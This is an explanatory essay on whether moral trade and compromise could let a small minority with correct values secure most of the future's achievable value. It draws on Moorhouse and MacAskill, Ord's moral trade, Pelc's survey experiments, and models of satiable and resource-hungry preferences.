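# Whether compromise and trade let a minority with correct values secure most achievable value

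## The argument and what it assumes

Advanced artificial intelligence may one day make some people and institutions far more powerful than anyone is now, and may open up the resources of other stars and galaxies. Those who decide how to use these resources will probably hold many different values. Moral philosophers have begun to ask whether the future would lose nearly all its potential value if only a few of the powerful had the correct values. It may not, because people who want different things can trade. A small group with the correct values could give others what they want in return for the resources the group most needs.

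Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop this argument in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The essay builds on Toby Ord's paper *Moral Trade* (2015) and Brian Tomasik's writing on compromise between value systems. Moral trade is an exchange after which each party thinks, by its own moral view, that the world is better or its duties are better met.

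The argument is a response to a pessimistic inference. If only a narrow range of possible futures secures most of the value within humanity's reach, and few people aim at that range, then humanity seems almost certain to miss it, and the expected value of the future seems barely above zero. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this inference naive. A small target is no obstacle in itself if enough effort goes into hitting it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, yet aircraft are common because engineers aimed at flight.

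That effort could come from nearly everyone, if people with power converge on the correct values and act on them. It could also come from a few people with the correct values, who then trade with the rest. Or the future might turn out well as a by-product of other aims. Moorhouse and MacAskill think general convergence is unlikely, and so is a lucky by-product, because it would take a remarkable coincidence. They think trade by a few is the most likely way to reach a very good future if the target is narrow, but only under the right conditions.

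### What the terms mean

The correct view is the moral view that determines how good the future actually is. Moral realists, who think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, take it to be the true view. Subjectivists, who think moral claims rest on the attitudes of whoever makes them, take it to be the view they would each hold after ideal reflection. MacAskill (2025) gives both readings in *Better Futures* so that both camps can follow the reasoning. On these readings, realists are all looking for the same minority, while each subjectivist is looking for people whose considered values match that subjectivist's own. Two subjectivists could therefore agree on every fact about a future society and still disagree about whether anyone in it holds the correct view.

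The argument assumes that moral views rank outcomes, and do so precisely enough to give them numerical values. It does not assume consequentialism, the doctrine that only outcomes make acts right or wrong. MacAskill leaves room for duties and for limits on what people may do in pursuit of a good future.

The value scale comes from *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), which defines a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well humanity's future could go. Such a future has a value of 1, and extinction with no morally valuable successor to humanity has a value of 0. Achievable value is the value of the best feasible future on the correct moral view, and other futures are valued as fractions of it. A mostly-great future has a value of at least 0.5.

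These fractions are defined by gambles, so a future worth 0.3 is exactly as good as a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction. A rise from 0.10 to 0.20 adds as much value as a rise from 0.45 to 0.55, so 0.5 is not a special threshold. A world that scores a low fraction can still be a wonderful place to live. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all happy and free, on an Earth that is again a natural paradise. On a view that counts the good lives which billions of galaxies could support, that society is worth a minute fraction of what was possible.

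The minority consists of those who hold the correct view and spend most of their resources on it. Its size is its share of power, not its headcount, because a party to a bargain can offer only what it controls. One person with a tenth of the world's resources counts as a tenth. Powerful AI systems that act on the correct view would count as well. Forethought considers minorities as small as about one part in a million, which by headcount would be around 8,000 people today.

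That range is so wide that a minority's task differs from one end to the other. A minority with 40 per cent of all power would come close to a mostly-great future just by using its own share well. If value on the correct view rises in proportion to resources, a minority with one part in a million would have to multiply what it could achieve alone by 500,000 to reach one.

### The narrow target

The argument first assumes that mostly-great futures are a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view "fussy" if, on that view, a mostly-great future is very unlikely (say, under 1 per cent), given that humanity survives and people try no harder than today to bring about the very best outcomes. They contend that most plausible views are fussy, partly because failings may multiply. In a toy model, they treat the value of a future as the product of independent factors, each equally likely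 to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 and one at the 99.9th percentile about 0.48, roughly fifteen times as much. A free and rich society could do well on most factors and still lose most of its value through, for example, its treatment of digital minds. They also argue that the best uses of resources may be much better than almost all others. The best use could be very specific. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, says that on almost all existing theories of how to value populations, the ideal future consists of the most efficient kind of life, copied over and over. MacAskill finds this hard to accept and proposes a theory on which variety has value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also concede that the narrow-target claim is not intuitively obvious. A reader who rejects it has less need of the argument from trade,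 since on an easygoing (non-fussy) view many futures would be good enough without trade.

### The premises

Moorhouse and MacAskill do not number their steps, but the conclusion needs six premises.

1. Some people with power hold the correct view and act on it.
2. Others want different things, so exchange can benefit both sides.
3. The terms of exchange leave the minority with enough to secure most achievable value.
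4. The parties strike such bargains and keep them.
5. What others do with their share, and any threats they carry out, do not cancel the result.
6. Power stays spread widely enough for all this to happen.

Premise 1 concerns motives as well as beliefs. The minority must want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, which philosophers call promoting the good *de dicto*. Someone who would stay with a favorite cause after learning that another did more good lacks this motive. They might still help bring about an excellent future, but only if their cause happened to be the right one, which would be a coincidence if only a narrow range of futures is excellent.

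Forethought gives several reasons to doubt that most people will meet this standard. People now agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these things are useful for almost any goal. This agreement may end once technology lets people pursue their final goals directly, because a life designed for the greatest pleasure could look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and more of it may make their views diverge. Moorhouse and MacAskill show how this could happen by modelling reflection as a random walk from a shared starting point. The expected distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart. The model is not independent evidence that disagreement will grow, because it leaves out any pull towards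 the truth, and a realist will say that good arguments exert one.

Realism and subjectivism raise different problems for premise 1. If realism is true, reflective people are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But the true morality may be strange and demanding, and people may choose not to learn it, or may learn it without changing how they act. If subjectivism is true, the gap between a person's morality and their motives is small, but different people have little reason to end up with the same morality. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want the greatest sum of pleasure, might disagree about which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. If the target is narrow, such a disagreement can mean that each person's ideal future lacks most of the value the other thinks it could have had.

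*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical commentary, argues that moral trade matters only if some people but not all hold correct views and those people also have significant power, which it considers a very specific and perhaps unlikely combination. The commentary is right that trade matters only in this middle case, since trade adds nothing if everyone already holds the correct view and cannot help if nobody does. But "some" covers everything from one part in a million to one half, and it would be odd to be confident that the truth lies outside so broad a range. The requirement of significant power is the more serious part of the objection, and how much power is enough depends on premise 3.

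For premise 2, Will MacAskill gives a simple case in a summary of the essay for the Effective Altruism Forum. Environmentalists, who want above all to preserve natural ecosystems, could take charge of the Earth, while total utilitarians, who want to spread joy as far as possible, could settle distant galaxies. Each group would then get most of what it wants. Other pairs of views are harder to reconcile. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human in its values with people who think that a great future must differ radically from humanity today. Trade between these two groups may be possible, but both care about who runs the future, and it is less obvious what either could give up without losing much of what it values.

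Premise 3 is much stronger than premise 2. An exchange can benefit both sides and still leave the minority with very little. For example, a group that starts with one millionth of achievable value and doubles it has only two millionths. To reach one half, the minority needs trading partners who will give up nearly everything it wants, or a correct view on which a small amount of resources secures most of the value. Much therefore depends on whether preferences are satiable, so that a modest share satisfies them almost completely, or resource-hungry, so that each further unit is worth about as much as the last. MacAskill expects more groups to become resource-hungry after the arrival of superintelligence, because by then they will have satisfied the wants that take fewer resources. He lists this first among the challenges to his argument.

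The remaining premises concern the setting in which trade takes place. Superintelligent advisers could find good bargains with little effort and help write contracts that nobody can break. But a majority might ban the goods that a minority values most, which would prevent any bargain over them. The worst danger under premise 5 is an executed threat, in which one party carries out a harm because another refused its demands. Premise 6 is closely tied to premise 1, because the fewer people hold power, the less likely it is that any of them holds the correct view.

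The argument needs all six premises to hold. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all six holding would be about 26 per cent. Independence is an artificial assumption, because a world that keeps power widely spread may also enforce contracts and restrain threats. Still, the conclusion is not necessarily likely just because each premise looks plausible.

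Moorhouse and MacAskill also assume that humanity survives, that no early decision closes off the best futures before the bargaining begins, and that people choose their future deliberately instead of leaving it to competition and natural selection. Their argument does not cover victory by force. The minority might win a war, but Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason why people with correct values would be better at winning one.

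### How confident its authors are

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1 per cent of what it could be. Some of the arguments in the Forethought essay raised his estimate to nearly 10 per cent, and deeper analysis then lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 per cent. In his forum summary, he adds "a big caveat" that the estimate excludes s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Such futures could be far worse than extinction, so including them could only lower the estimate.

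An expected value is an average over possible futures, so none of these figures is the probability that trade succeeds. An expected value of 7 per cent could mean a 7 per cent chance of the best feasible future and otherwise almost nothing. It could also mean a guaranteed future worth 7 per cent of the best feasible one, in which trade brings real gains but falls far short of a mostly-great result.

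The change from 1 to 10 per cent affects what people should work on. Let *S* be the probability that humanity survives and *F* the expected value of the future if it does, as a fraction of the value of the best future. Removing every risk to survival would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, and raising all surviving futures to the level of the best would add *S* × (1 − *F*). MacAskill illustrates this with *S* at 80 per cent and *F* at 10 per cent. The gains are then 0.02 and 0.72, so the second is 36 times as large as the first. With *F* at 1 per cent, it is 396 times as large. MacAskill's change of mind therefore makes the second gain much smaller relative to the first, but it remains the larger of the two.

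All these figures are judgements. MacAskill presents the last as his best guess, and a guess that can rise tenfold after he meets new arguments is only weakly constrained by evidence. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the prospect of trade and the other considerations in their essay justify much more optimism than the narrow target alone would suggest, but they do not think these make a mostly-great future likely, even if nothing blocks it.

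## How exchange between people with different values creates gains

Ordinary trade works because people differ in what they own, what they can make and what they like. Two children who prefer each other's packed lunches can both gain by swapping, without anyone making more food. Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) applies the same reasoning to moral disagreement. It defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, including "mixed" trades in which one side takes money. If two charity directors swap a car for a website redesign, that isn't moral trade, even if both think the world has improved, because the swap depends on their different needs and would work just as well if they had the same moral views.

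### Two trades

Ord's main example involves two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants above all to reduce farm animals' suffering, and she gives about $100 a year to charities that fight poverty. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to such charities. He eats meat because he finds it slightly more convenient and thinks animals do not matter morally. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if Paul becomes a vegetarian. Either can end the arrangement at any time, and once a year each asks how the other is keeping it up.

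Paul gives up the small convenience of eating meat, and in return Victoria raises her gift to people in poverty to 1 per cent of her income. If she earns $50,000, her gift rises from $100 to $500 a year. For the extra $400, Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering, because two people now abstain from meat instead of one. Without the trade, Paul would not give up meat for the animals' sake, and Victoria does not care enough about poverty to give 1 per cent. Both gain because each gives up something they value little and the other values highly.

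Two people can trade even when they want opposite things. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity fighting a bill in Congress, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity that supports it. The gifts would roughly cancel out. Both think well of Oxfam, so they agree to send it the $2,000 instead.

The two planned donations need not be equal. If Christopher had planned to give $10,000, each could redirect $1,000 and he would still have $9,000 for gun control. The trade can also work when they disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then thinks the two opposing gifts have a net value of $500 to their own cause, and should prefer the deal if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign. Even someone convinced that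 the opposing gift would achieve nothing should accept if a dollar to Oxfam does more than half as much good, since Oxfam receives two dollars for every one that their own campaign loses.

Some gains are harder to share. Suppose two people plan to spend Sunday afternoon on separate moral projects, though they would get much more done by working together on one. Each values working apart at 10 points, joint work on their own project at 16 and joint work on the other's at 8. Either joint plan leaves one of them below the disagreement point, which is what each gets without a bargain, in this case 10 points. Ord's solution is to toss a coin between the two joint plans, which has an expected value of 12 points for each person. The person who gets their way can also make a side payment by moving some of their charitable donations to a charity of the other's choice.

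Trades of this kind already happen on a small scale. In 1987 the charity Conservation International bought $650,000 of Bolivia's debt at a discount in return for protected areas in the Amazon. In an early draft titled *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, the Oxford political scientist Krzysztof Pelc treats this as a moral trade and counts more than 140 similar swaps since. Before the American elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped supporters of the minor candidate Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with Democrats in safe ones. In 2012 a law professor tried to use a site called Repledge to arrange the same kind of trade between party donors that Rebecca and Christopher make over gun charities, but it closed before anyone had traded. Ord blames unresolved legal questions, after the Federal Election Commission split 3–3 on the site's request for advice, while Pelc says the commission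 eventually approved the site and the founder ran out of money.

### Trust, and the incentive to pretend

Ord thinks lack of trust is the main practical obstacle, and he divides it into two problems. The first is factual trust, which is trust that the other party will keep the promise. A greengrocer's customer can inspect the apples before paying, but Victoria does not see what Paul eats.

Pelc's model of two rival donors shows how strong the temptation to cheat can be. Each dollar by which a party outfunds its rival is worth *p* to that party's donor, and each dollar given to a charity that both donors like is worth *c* to each of them. If both give $100 to their parties, the gifts cancel out and are worth 0. If they agree to give to the charity instead, and both do, each gets 200*c*. A donor who secretly gives to the party while the other keeps the deal gets 100*p* + 100*c*, which is more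 than 200*c* whenever *p* is greater than *c*. But a donor for whom *p* is not greater than *c* would have given to the charity without a deal, so everyone with a reason to make the deal also has a reason to break it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

Friends can often rely on each other's honesty. Other people can show receipts each year and end the deal if one side has lapsed, which gives both a reason to keep it going. They can also put money into escrow and forfeit it if they break their word. Consequentialists are harder to trust because, as Ord notes, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong to complete one's side of a deal if nobody can enforce it and no reputation is at stake. Someone with a rigid rule against breaking promises is a safer partner. A minority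 of consequentialists may therefore depend more than their partners do on the unbreakable contracts that superintelligent advisers might write.

Better contracts would do little to solve Ord's second problem, counterfactual trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal, and Paul has to believe that she would not have raised her donations anyway. If either is wrong, one of them has given something up for nothing. No court can check what would have happened, and Paul may not know whether he would have become a vegetarian in three years' time. Ord therefore expects such trades to work best over short periods, between friends or people of known character. Ordinary commerce mostly avoids this problem because buyers don't expect sellers to give their goods away.

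The same uncertainty gives people a reason to pretend. Someone who has no wish to eat meat can claim that he is about to start, and someone with mild convictions can exaggerate them to get better terms. People may also change what they actually do. Ord imagines a man who thinks that animals have no moral value and starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop. Values could change in the same way. If a group receives more for a concession when it objects more strongly to making it, the group has a reason to strengthen its objection.

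Ord accepts that these incentives could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but doubts they could make it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers that they believed did more harm than good. This is only partly reassuring, because each offer could look worthwhile to the person making it even if the practice as a whole did harm. A vegetarian who pays a meat-eater sees one person change his diet, while the encouragement to start eating meat comes from all such offers together.

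### What Americans said they would accept

Pelc ran two survey experiments in 2024 to test whether people would agree to trades like Rebecca and Christopher's. The first surveyed 2,244 Americans, with quotas for party, sex and age. Each respondent imagined having $100 for a political cause and meeting Taylor, who intended to give $100 to the opposing cause. The causes were Democratic and Republican for half the respondents, and pro-choice and pro-life for the rest. A mutual friend then suggested that both give their money instead to a charity, which the respondent had chosen from a children's hospital, an animal shelter and an environmental organisation. 86.2 per cent agreed in the party version and 73 per cent in the reproductive rights version.

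Surprised by these figures, Pelc designed the second experiment to make the deal less appealing. He ran it from 1 to 4 November 2024, in the last days of the presidential campaign. The 2,139 participants all identified as Democrats or Republicans. The alternative cause was now the conservation of public parks, which he expected few people to feel strongly about. About 83 per cent still accepted the deal, though strong partisans were less willing than moderate ones (78 versus 88 per cent).

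Pelc also randomly varied whether the partner was a moderate or a strongly committed opponent. He had predicted that the deal would be more attractive with a committed opponent, who gives up more by abstaining. But acceptance was almost the same, at 83 per cent with a committed opponent and 82 per cent with a moderate. Pelc suggests that a dislike of dealing with zealots may have offset the larger moral gain. His own model allows a simpler explanation, which is that the deal keeps $100 from the other party however committed the partner is, so the respondent gains the same amount.

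In the first study, Pelc asked respondents their main reason for hesitating. The largest group, 38 per cent, chose "none of the above". The most common specific concern, at 25 per cent, was that Taylor would not keep the bargain, which fits Ord's view of the main obstacle. But the question covered only factual trust, because the scenario told respondents what Taylor would do without a deal. In the version about reproductive rights, 29 per cent chose one of two principled worries, either that people should not make deals over moral beliefs or that they would be betraying their own beliefs, while 23 per cent distrusted Taylor.

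In the second study, Pelc tested whether a completed trade lowers hostility by asking respondents whether some of the other party's points were valid, and whether they would like to do a paid online task with someone like their partner. Half answered before the trade question, and half afterwards, once they had learned that the partner had agreed. Those who had been through the trade were slightly warmer, but the difference was not statistically significant, and Pelc concludes in the draft that trades alone do not demonstrably bring opponents closer. In the abstract of a later version, *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, Pelc is more hopeful and suggests that taking part in moral trade may reduce polarisation by fostering political tolerance. The abstract describes two experiments with the same total number of respondents as in the draft but gives no figures for this effect, so the question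 remains open.

All these trades were hypothetical, and it is easy to be generous to a children's hospital when nobody actually loses $100. The high acceptance rates are good evidence that most people do not find such deals repugnant, but much weaker evidence that they would seek them out or keep to them.

### Moral objections

One objection is that trade makes people complicit in what their partners do. A minority might trade its say over the Milky Way for distant galaxies, knowing that the Milky Way's new owners will do things there that it thinks are wrong. Writers on consumer ethics disagree about a similar question. *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit In Global Labour Injustice?* argues that shoppers are complicit, in at least two senses, in the mistreatment of the workers who make what they buy. *Against Market Complicity* replies that trading with people does not make anyone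 responsible for decisions they have no power over.

That reply may work better for a shopper than for a party to a large negotiated bargain, which can often attach conditions to what it hands over. A minority that could have obtained a ban on cruelty in the Milky Way but never asked for one would bear some responsibility for the cruelty. Still, the objection leaves many trades open. Ord points out that a side constraint, a rule against doing certain things whatever the benefit, forbids only trades that require the agent to break it, and neither Victoria nor Rebecca does anything she thinks is wrong.

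Others object to rewarding people for what they ought to do anyway. If a good act has moral worth only when someone does it from duty or compassion, then Paul's abstinence may have none. Ord replies that Victoria's act of persuading him may still have worth, and that it would be puzzling if, under a moral theory, a world where the poor receive help were no better. Societies also use the threat of prison to deter murder, and few people complain that this gives potential murderers the wrong reason not to kill. Ord answers virtue ethicists, who care most about character, with Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, at first perhaps for the wrong reasons. A few years of not eating meat might make Paul more compassionate.

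These replies show that such trades have some value under most moral theories. But if the correct theory gives weight to motives, good conduct offered in exchange for something may be worth less than the same conduct offered freely. Trade may then secure only part of achievable value, because it changes what people do more reliably than why they do it.

Some views forbid bargaining over principles. A Kantian, for whom moral rules hold universally, may object that in a trade one person does the right thing only if another does something in return. Pelc argues that a Kantian could defend the trade because a freely chosen exchange respects the other person's reason and agency. Many of his respondents may still have shared the discomfort. In the first study, before asking about trade, he told some of them how members of Congress swap votes. He expected this to make moral trade seem normal, but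 it made them less willing to trade. The effect was stronger among people who judged by duties and rules, and it disappeared among those who judged mainly by consequences.

Attitudes to other contested exchanges are similar. Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019), in *Paying for Kidneys?*, surveyed 2,666 US residents about payments to kidney donors. Many supported or opposed payment regardless of how many extra transplants it would bring, and only about 18 per cent would switch to favouring it if the gain were large enough. The minority can still trade with a partner who has such commitments over other things, but no offer will persuade the partner to trade something they hold sacred, even if the minority needs it.

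### From small trades to galaxies

Present-day cases show that the mechanism works and that many people find it acceptable, but they give little evidence of how large the gains could be. In Pelc's surveys each side gave up $100, and the gifts to the two parties would largely have cancelled out, so neither side lost much by agreeing. A minority with a thousandth of all power would be asking others to part with almost everything they own. Ord doubts that moral trade could match the gains from ordinary trade, partly because counterfactual trust is hard to establish. That problem may be less severe for galaxies, because few would expect a group to give away a galaxy it owns. Such a group is more like the greengrocer than Paul. The problem would return if the minority paid others to change their conduct, for instance to treat digital minds better.

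Gains also depend on whether people still differ in useful ways once technology has matured. Forethought lists four differences that could persist.

- **Kind of resource.** Some groups may want star systems with rocky planets they can live on, while others want to preserve the most beautiful regions of space.
- **Location.** Some may care especially about our own solar system, while others are indifferent to where their resources lie.
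- **Time preference.** Some may want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people now alive, while others do not mind when they get them.
- **Attitude to risk.** Even an advanced society may be unable to find out whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. Groups that mind such uncertainty less can take the doubtful claims and leave the safe ones to others.

Groups that value different things can both gain a lot from trade. Suppose that a thousand galaxies are within reach and that two groups each own half of every one. The first group cares only about the Milky Way, and the second values all galaxies equally, so each starts with half of what it wants. If the first group exchanges its share of the other 999 galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way, it gets everything it wants and the second group gets 99.9 per cent. If the second group started with only a thousandth of each galaxy, the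 same exchange would still benefit both, but the second group would be giving a thousandth of one galaxy for nearly all of the other 999. Whether the first group would accept such lopsided terms depends on bargaining power.

Differences in time preference can be large too. A group that discounts the future at 3 per cent a year values a unit of resources a century from now at about a twentieth of a unit today. It would gain by promising a patient minority up to 19 units in a century in return for one unit today.

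Much of today's trade in shares happens because people make different forecasts, but such differences may matter less in the future. One investor sells because she expects the price to fall, and another buys because he expects it to rise. If both had superintelligent advisers with the same evidence, they would disagree less often and so trade less. Little would be lost, since at most one of them could have been right about the price. Better evidence would also remove the need for some moral trades. If Rebecca and Christopher disagree only about whether gun laws save lives, settling that question would let them support the same campaign.

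Differences in what people ultimately value may persist whatever the evidence, but they do not always leave room for trade. Pelc describes an ideal case in which everyone cares about a single issue of their own and is indifferent to everyone else's. If trade took no money or effort, each person could exchange support with all the others, and the population would be as satisfied as one in complete moral agreement. As issues line up along a single axis, as he thinks they have in American politics, people have less to offer that they do not mind giving up. Two groups that both wanted every galaxy as soon as possible, for incompatible purposes, would have almost nothing to exchange unless they found a hybrid good, a single use of the same resources that both value highly.

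## Satiable and resource-hungry preferences

A group that would be content with one galaxy would lose little by giving up all the others. A minority can therefore gain more from trade when other people need fewer resources to satisfy their preferences. Whether it gains enough depends on how many resources it takes to secure most of the value on the correct view.

### How value grows with resources

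Let *V*(*r*) be the value, on some view, of putting *r* units of resources to their best use. *V* is linear if *V*(*r*) = *ar* for some constant *a*, so that every unit adds the same value. It is strictly concave if each unit adds less than the one before, and bounded if *V*(*r*) never exceeds some fixed number, however large *r* becomes.

| Value function | Shape | Value of 1 unit | Value of 100 units | Value of 10,000 units |
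|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* | linear | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| √*r* | strictly concave, unbounded | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| *r*/(*r* + 1) | strictly concave, bounded | 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |

Only the last of these preferences is satiable. With √*r*, a quarter of all resources yields half the total value, more than under a linear function, but a millionth yields only a thousandth.

A bound does not guarantee satiable preferences either. In the function *r*/(*r* + *k*), *k* units of resources give half of the maximum value and 99*k* units give 99 per cent. If *k* is one solar system, a tiny share of space gives almost all of the value. But according to Moorhouse and MacAskill, humanity could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If *k* were a trillion galaxies, half of those 20 billion would give 50.5 per cent of the value of having them all, so the function would be almost linear over the resources available.

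Many people probably have mixed preferences. Economists describe one kind of mixture with a quasilinear function, *U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*, where *f* is strictly concave. Forethought takes *x* to be goods for oneself and *y* to be altruistic goods, though *y* can stand for anything a person values equally however much they already have. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives an example in which *x* dollars spent on food, shelter and comforts are worth √*x*, and each dollar spent on simulated copies of oneself is worth 0.025. The next dollar spent on food, shelter and comforts is worth 1/(2√*x*), which falls to 0.025 when *x* reaches 400. A person with $500 therefore spends 80 per cent of it on these goods and looks satiable, while a person with $1 million and the same preferences spends 0.04 per cent on them and is plainly resource-hungry.

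This suggests that the minority should bargain early. Forethought notes that a bargain today might give people with quasilinear preferences most of what they want by providing the goods they tire of quickly, but that they would be much harder to satisfy once they were rich. Bargaining early has this advantage only if they don't look ahead, because someone who already knows that they will want a million copies of themselves has no reason to sell their claim to a galaxy for little while they are poor.

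### Four cases

The correct view may be satiable or resource-hungry, and so may the preferences of everyone else.

| | Others are satiable | Others are resource-hungry |
|---|---|---|
| **The correct view is satiable** | Everyone can have nearly all they want | The minority's own holding may be enough |
| **The correct view is resource-hungry** | The minority can gain enormously if it owns something that others still want | The minority stays close to its own share, with some exceptions |

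The minority may not need to trade at all if the correct view is satiable. If the common-sense utopia of a hundred billion happy people on a restored Earth is close to the best possible future, the minority would need only a single planetary system to achieve it. With one millionth of all resources, it would own 20,000 galaxies. It would mainly need to keep what it has, though on some satiable views, terrible things others do elsewhere could still ruin the result.

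When one side is satiable and the other is not, an extremely unequal division can suit both. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider a conflict between humans and "super-beneficiaries", digital minds that derive far more well-being from resources than humans can. Such minds might run thousands of times faster than a brain, cost much less to keep alive, or feel pleasures beyond the human range. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99 per cent and humans 0.01 per cent. For a total utilitarian, the unequal split is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because 0.01 per cent of an economy that included such minds would still make people extremely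 rich.

This split would be nearly ideal whichever of the two views is correct. It also requires no generosity if neither side knows who would win a struggle for control. Suppose humans would win everything with probability *p*, the digital minds would win everything otherwise, and each view assigns a value of 0 to the other side's victory. The ordinary human view then favours the split whenever *p* is below 90 per cent, and the utilitarian view favours it whenever *p* is above 0.01 per cent. Outside that range, one side is so confident of winning that it has nothing to gain from the split.

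Shulman and Bostrom think such a division would be hard to sustain. Digital minds can copy themselves quickly, so their claims on any shared fund could grow without limit. If every mind had a right to the same basic income, the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of contented digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, and ask whether it would be acceptable to engineer their consent. They also point out that designers could give minds preferences that need almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist, so satiable preferences could become common by design. This would help a minority with a resource-hungry view only if the easily satisfied minds controlled resources they could give up.

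### One near galaxy and a thousand far ones

An example shows how much a minority with a resource-hungry view could gain from satiable partners. Suppose there is one galaxy nearby and 1,000 far away, and the minority owns 1 per cent of each. On the correct view all galaxies are worth the same, so the minority starts with 10.01 of the 1,001 galaxies, or 1 per cent of achievable value. The majority values the near galaxy at 1 and all the far ones together at 0.001, so its starting share of 99 per cent of everything is worth 0.99099 to it.

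The minority now trades its hundredth of the near galaxy for the majority's 990 far galaxies. It ends up with 1,000 of the 1,001 galaxies, or 99.9 per cent of achievable value. The majority also gains, because it values the far galaxies it gives up at 0.00099 and the piece of the near one it receives at 0.01. Its total rises to 1.

The minority would have gained by receiving anything more than a hundredth of a far galaxy, and the majority by giving as many as 990. The example uses the upper limit, which favours the minority most. Bargaining power would determine where between these limits the two sides settled.

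The result also depends on how much the majority values the far galaxies. If it valued them at 0.1 in total, it would give at most 100 of them for the minority's piece of the near galaxy, and the minority would reach 11 per cent of achievable value. If it valued them at 1 in total, as much as the near galaxy, it would give at most 10, and the minority would reach 2 per cent. If it valued every galaxy equally, it would trade galaxies only one for one, and the minority would stay at 1 per cent.

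The minority's starting share also matters. At the original values, a minority with one millionth of each galaxy could buy at most one far galaxy with its piece of the near one. That would multiply its holding by about a thousand, but leave it with only 0.1 per cent of achievable value. It would need to start with about one part in two thousand to reach one half. Trade on these terms could therefore work for quite a small minority, but not for the smallest that Forethought considers.

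The majority in this example trades because it does not yet own all of the one galaxy it cares about. If it already did, it would lose almost nothing by giving up the far galaxies, but the minority would have nothing to offer in return. A satiated group loses little by giving up its surplus but has no reason to trade it, so it may leave the surplus idle or let someone else take it. It might also give the surplus away, but then the minority would be relying on goodwill.

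The minority must therefore own something that satiable people still want, and safe holdings are a promising candidate. Someone who needs only one galaxy would rather own one for certain than hold claims to any number of galaxies that have a 10 per cent chance of all being free of aliens and a 90 per cent chance of all being taken. A group with linear preferences would prefer the claims if they covered more than ten galaxies. Forethought expects people with satiable preferences to trade most of their resources in this way for guaranteed holdings near Earth. The minority would have to own some of those holdings to sell them.

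### Hybrid goods

When both sides are resource-hungry and want the same galaxies, their one remaining way to gain is to find a hybrid good that both value highly. Forethought imagines hedonists, who care only about bliss, and others who care mainly about wisdom. If each group built its own society, each would regard the other's as largely a waste. They could instead build societies whose members are both very blissful and very wise. The two views are resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both.

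People with similar values may find compromise harder than people with very different ones. Forethought gives the example of two believers who agree that worship matters most but worship different gods. Nobody can worship both gods at once, so no hybrid would satisfy both believers. Either could probably gain more by trading with someone who cares mostly about the environment. Two hedonists who agree that only pleasure matters, but disagree about which experience is most pleasant, may be in the same position.

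Suppose two linear views do have a hybrid good that is worth 80 per cent as much on each view as the best use of the same resources. If each view's holders own half of all resources and use them separately, each side gets 50 per cent of what it wants. If they put all their resources into the hybrid instead, each side gets 80 per cent.

A minority with 1 per cent of resources gains much less. Without a deal, the majority gets 99 per cent of what it wants from its own resources. If the minority devotes its 1 per cent to the hybrid, the majority gains 0.8 percentage points. Each percentage point of resources that the majority converts loses it 0.2 points, so it can convert at most 4 per cent of the total before the deal leaves it worse off. The hybrid then uses at most 5 per cent of all resources, which is worth 4 per cent of achievable value to the minority. The minority gets that much only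 if it takes the whole gain from the deal.

More generally, if the hybrid scores *q* on both views and the minority's share is *m*, the same reasoning limits the minority to at most *qm*/(1 − *q*) of achievable value, as long as the hybrid needs no more than the total resources available. With *q* at 0.8, the minority needs 12.5 per cent of all resources to reach half of achievable value. To reach half with a share of 1 per cent, it needs a hybrid that scores at least 98 per cent on both views, and with a share of one in a million it needs one that scores about 99.9998 per cent.

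Forethought argues that a hybrid good can at most double the value that each of two partners gets, but this limit applies only to equal partners, who start with half of everything. A small minority could in principle multiply its value a hundredfold by dealing with a single partner, if the hybrid were good enough. But nearly perfect hybrids are unlikely if, as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, the best use of resources on any linear view is much better than almost every other use. As weak support, they cite a preliminary survey that asked people to compare the two most intense experiences of their lives. More than half said the first was at least twice as intense as the second. If the experiences closest to the best one are often only half as good, then a society designed partly for wisdom might score far below 98 per cent on bliss.

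Memories of intense experiences are a poor guide to what future minds could feel, and intensity is not the same as value. Still, the burden of proof is on anyone who hopes for a nearly perfect hybrid, because the two views would have to agree on almost every detail of how to use matter and energy while disagreeing about why.

### Whether other people's wants will run out

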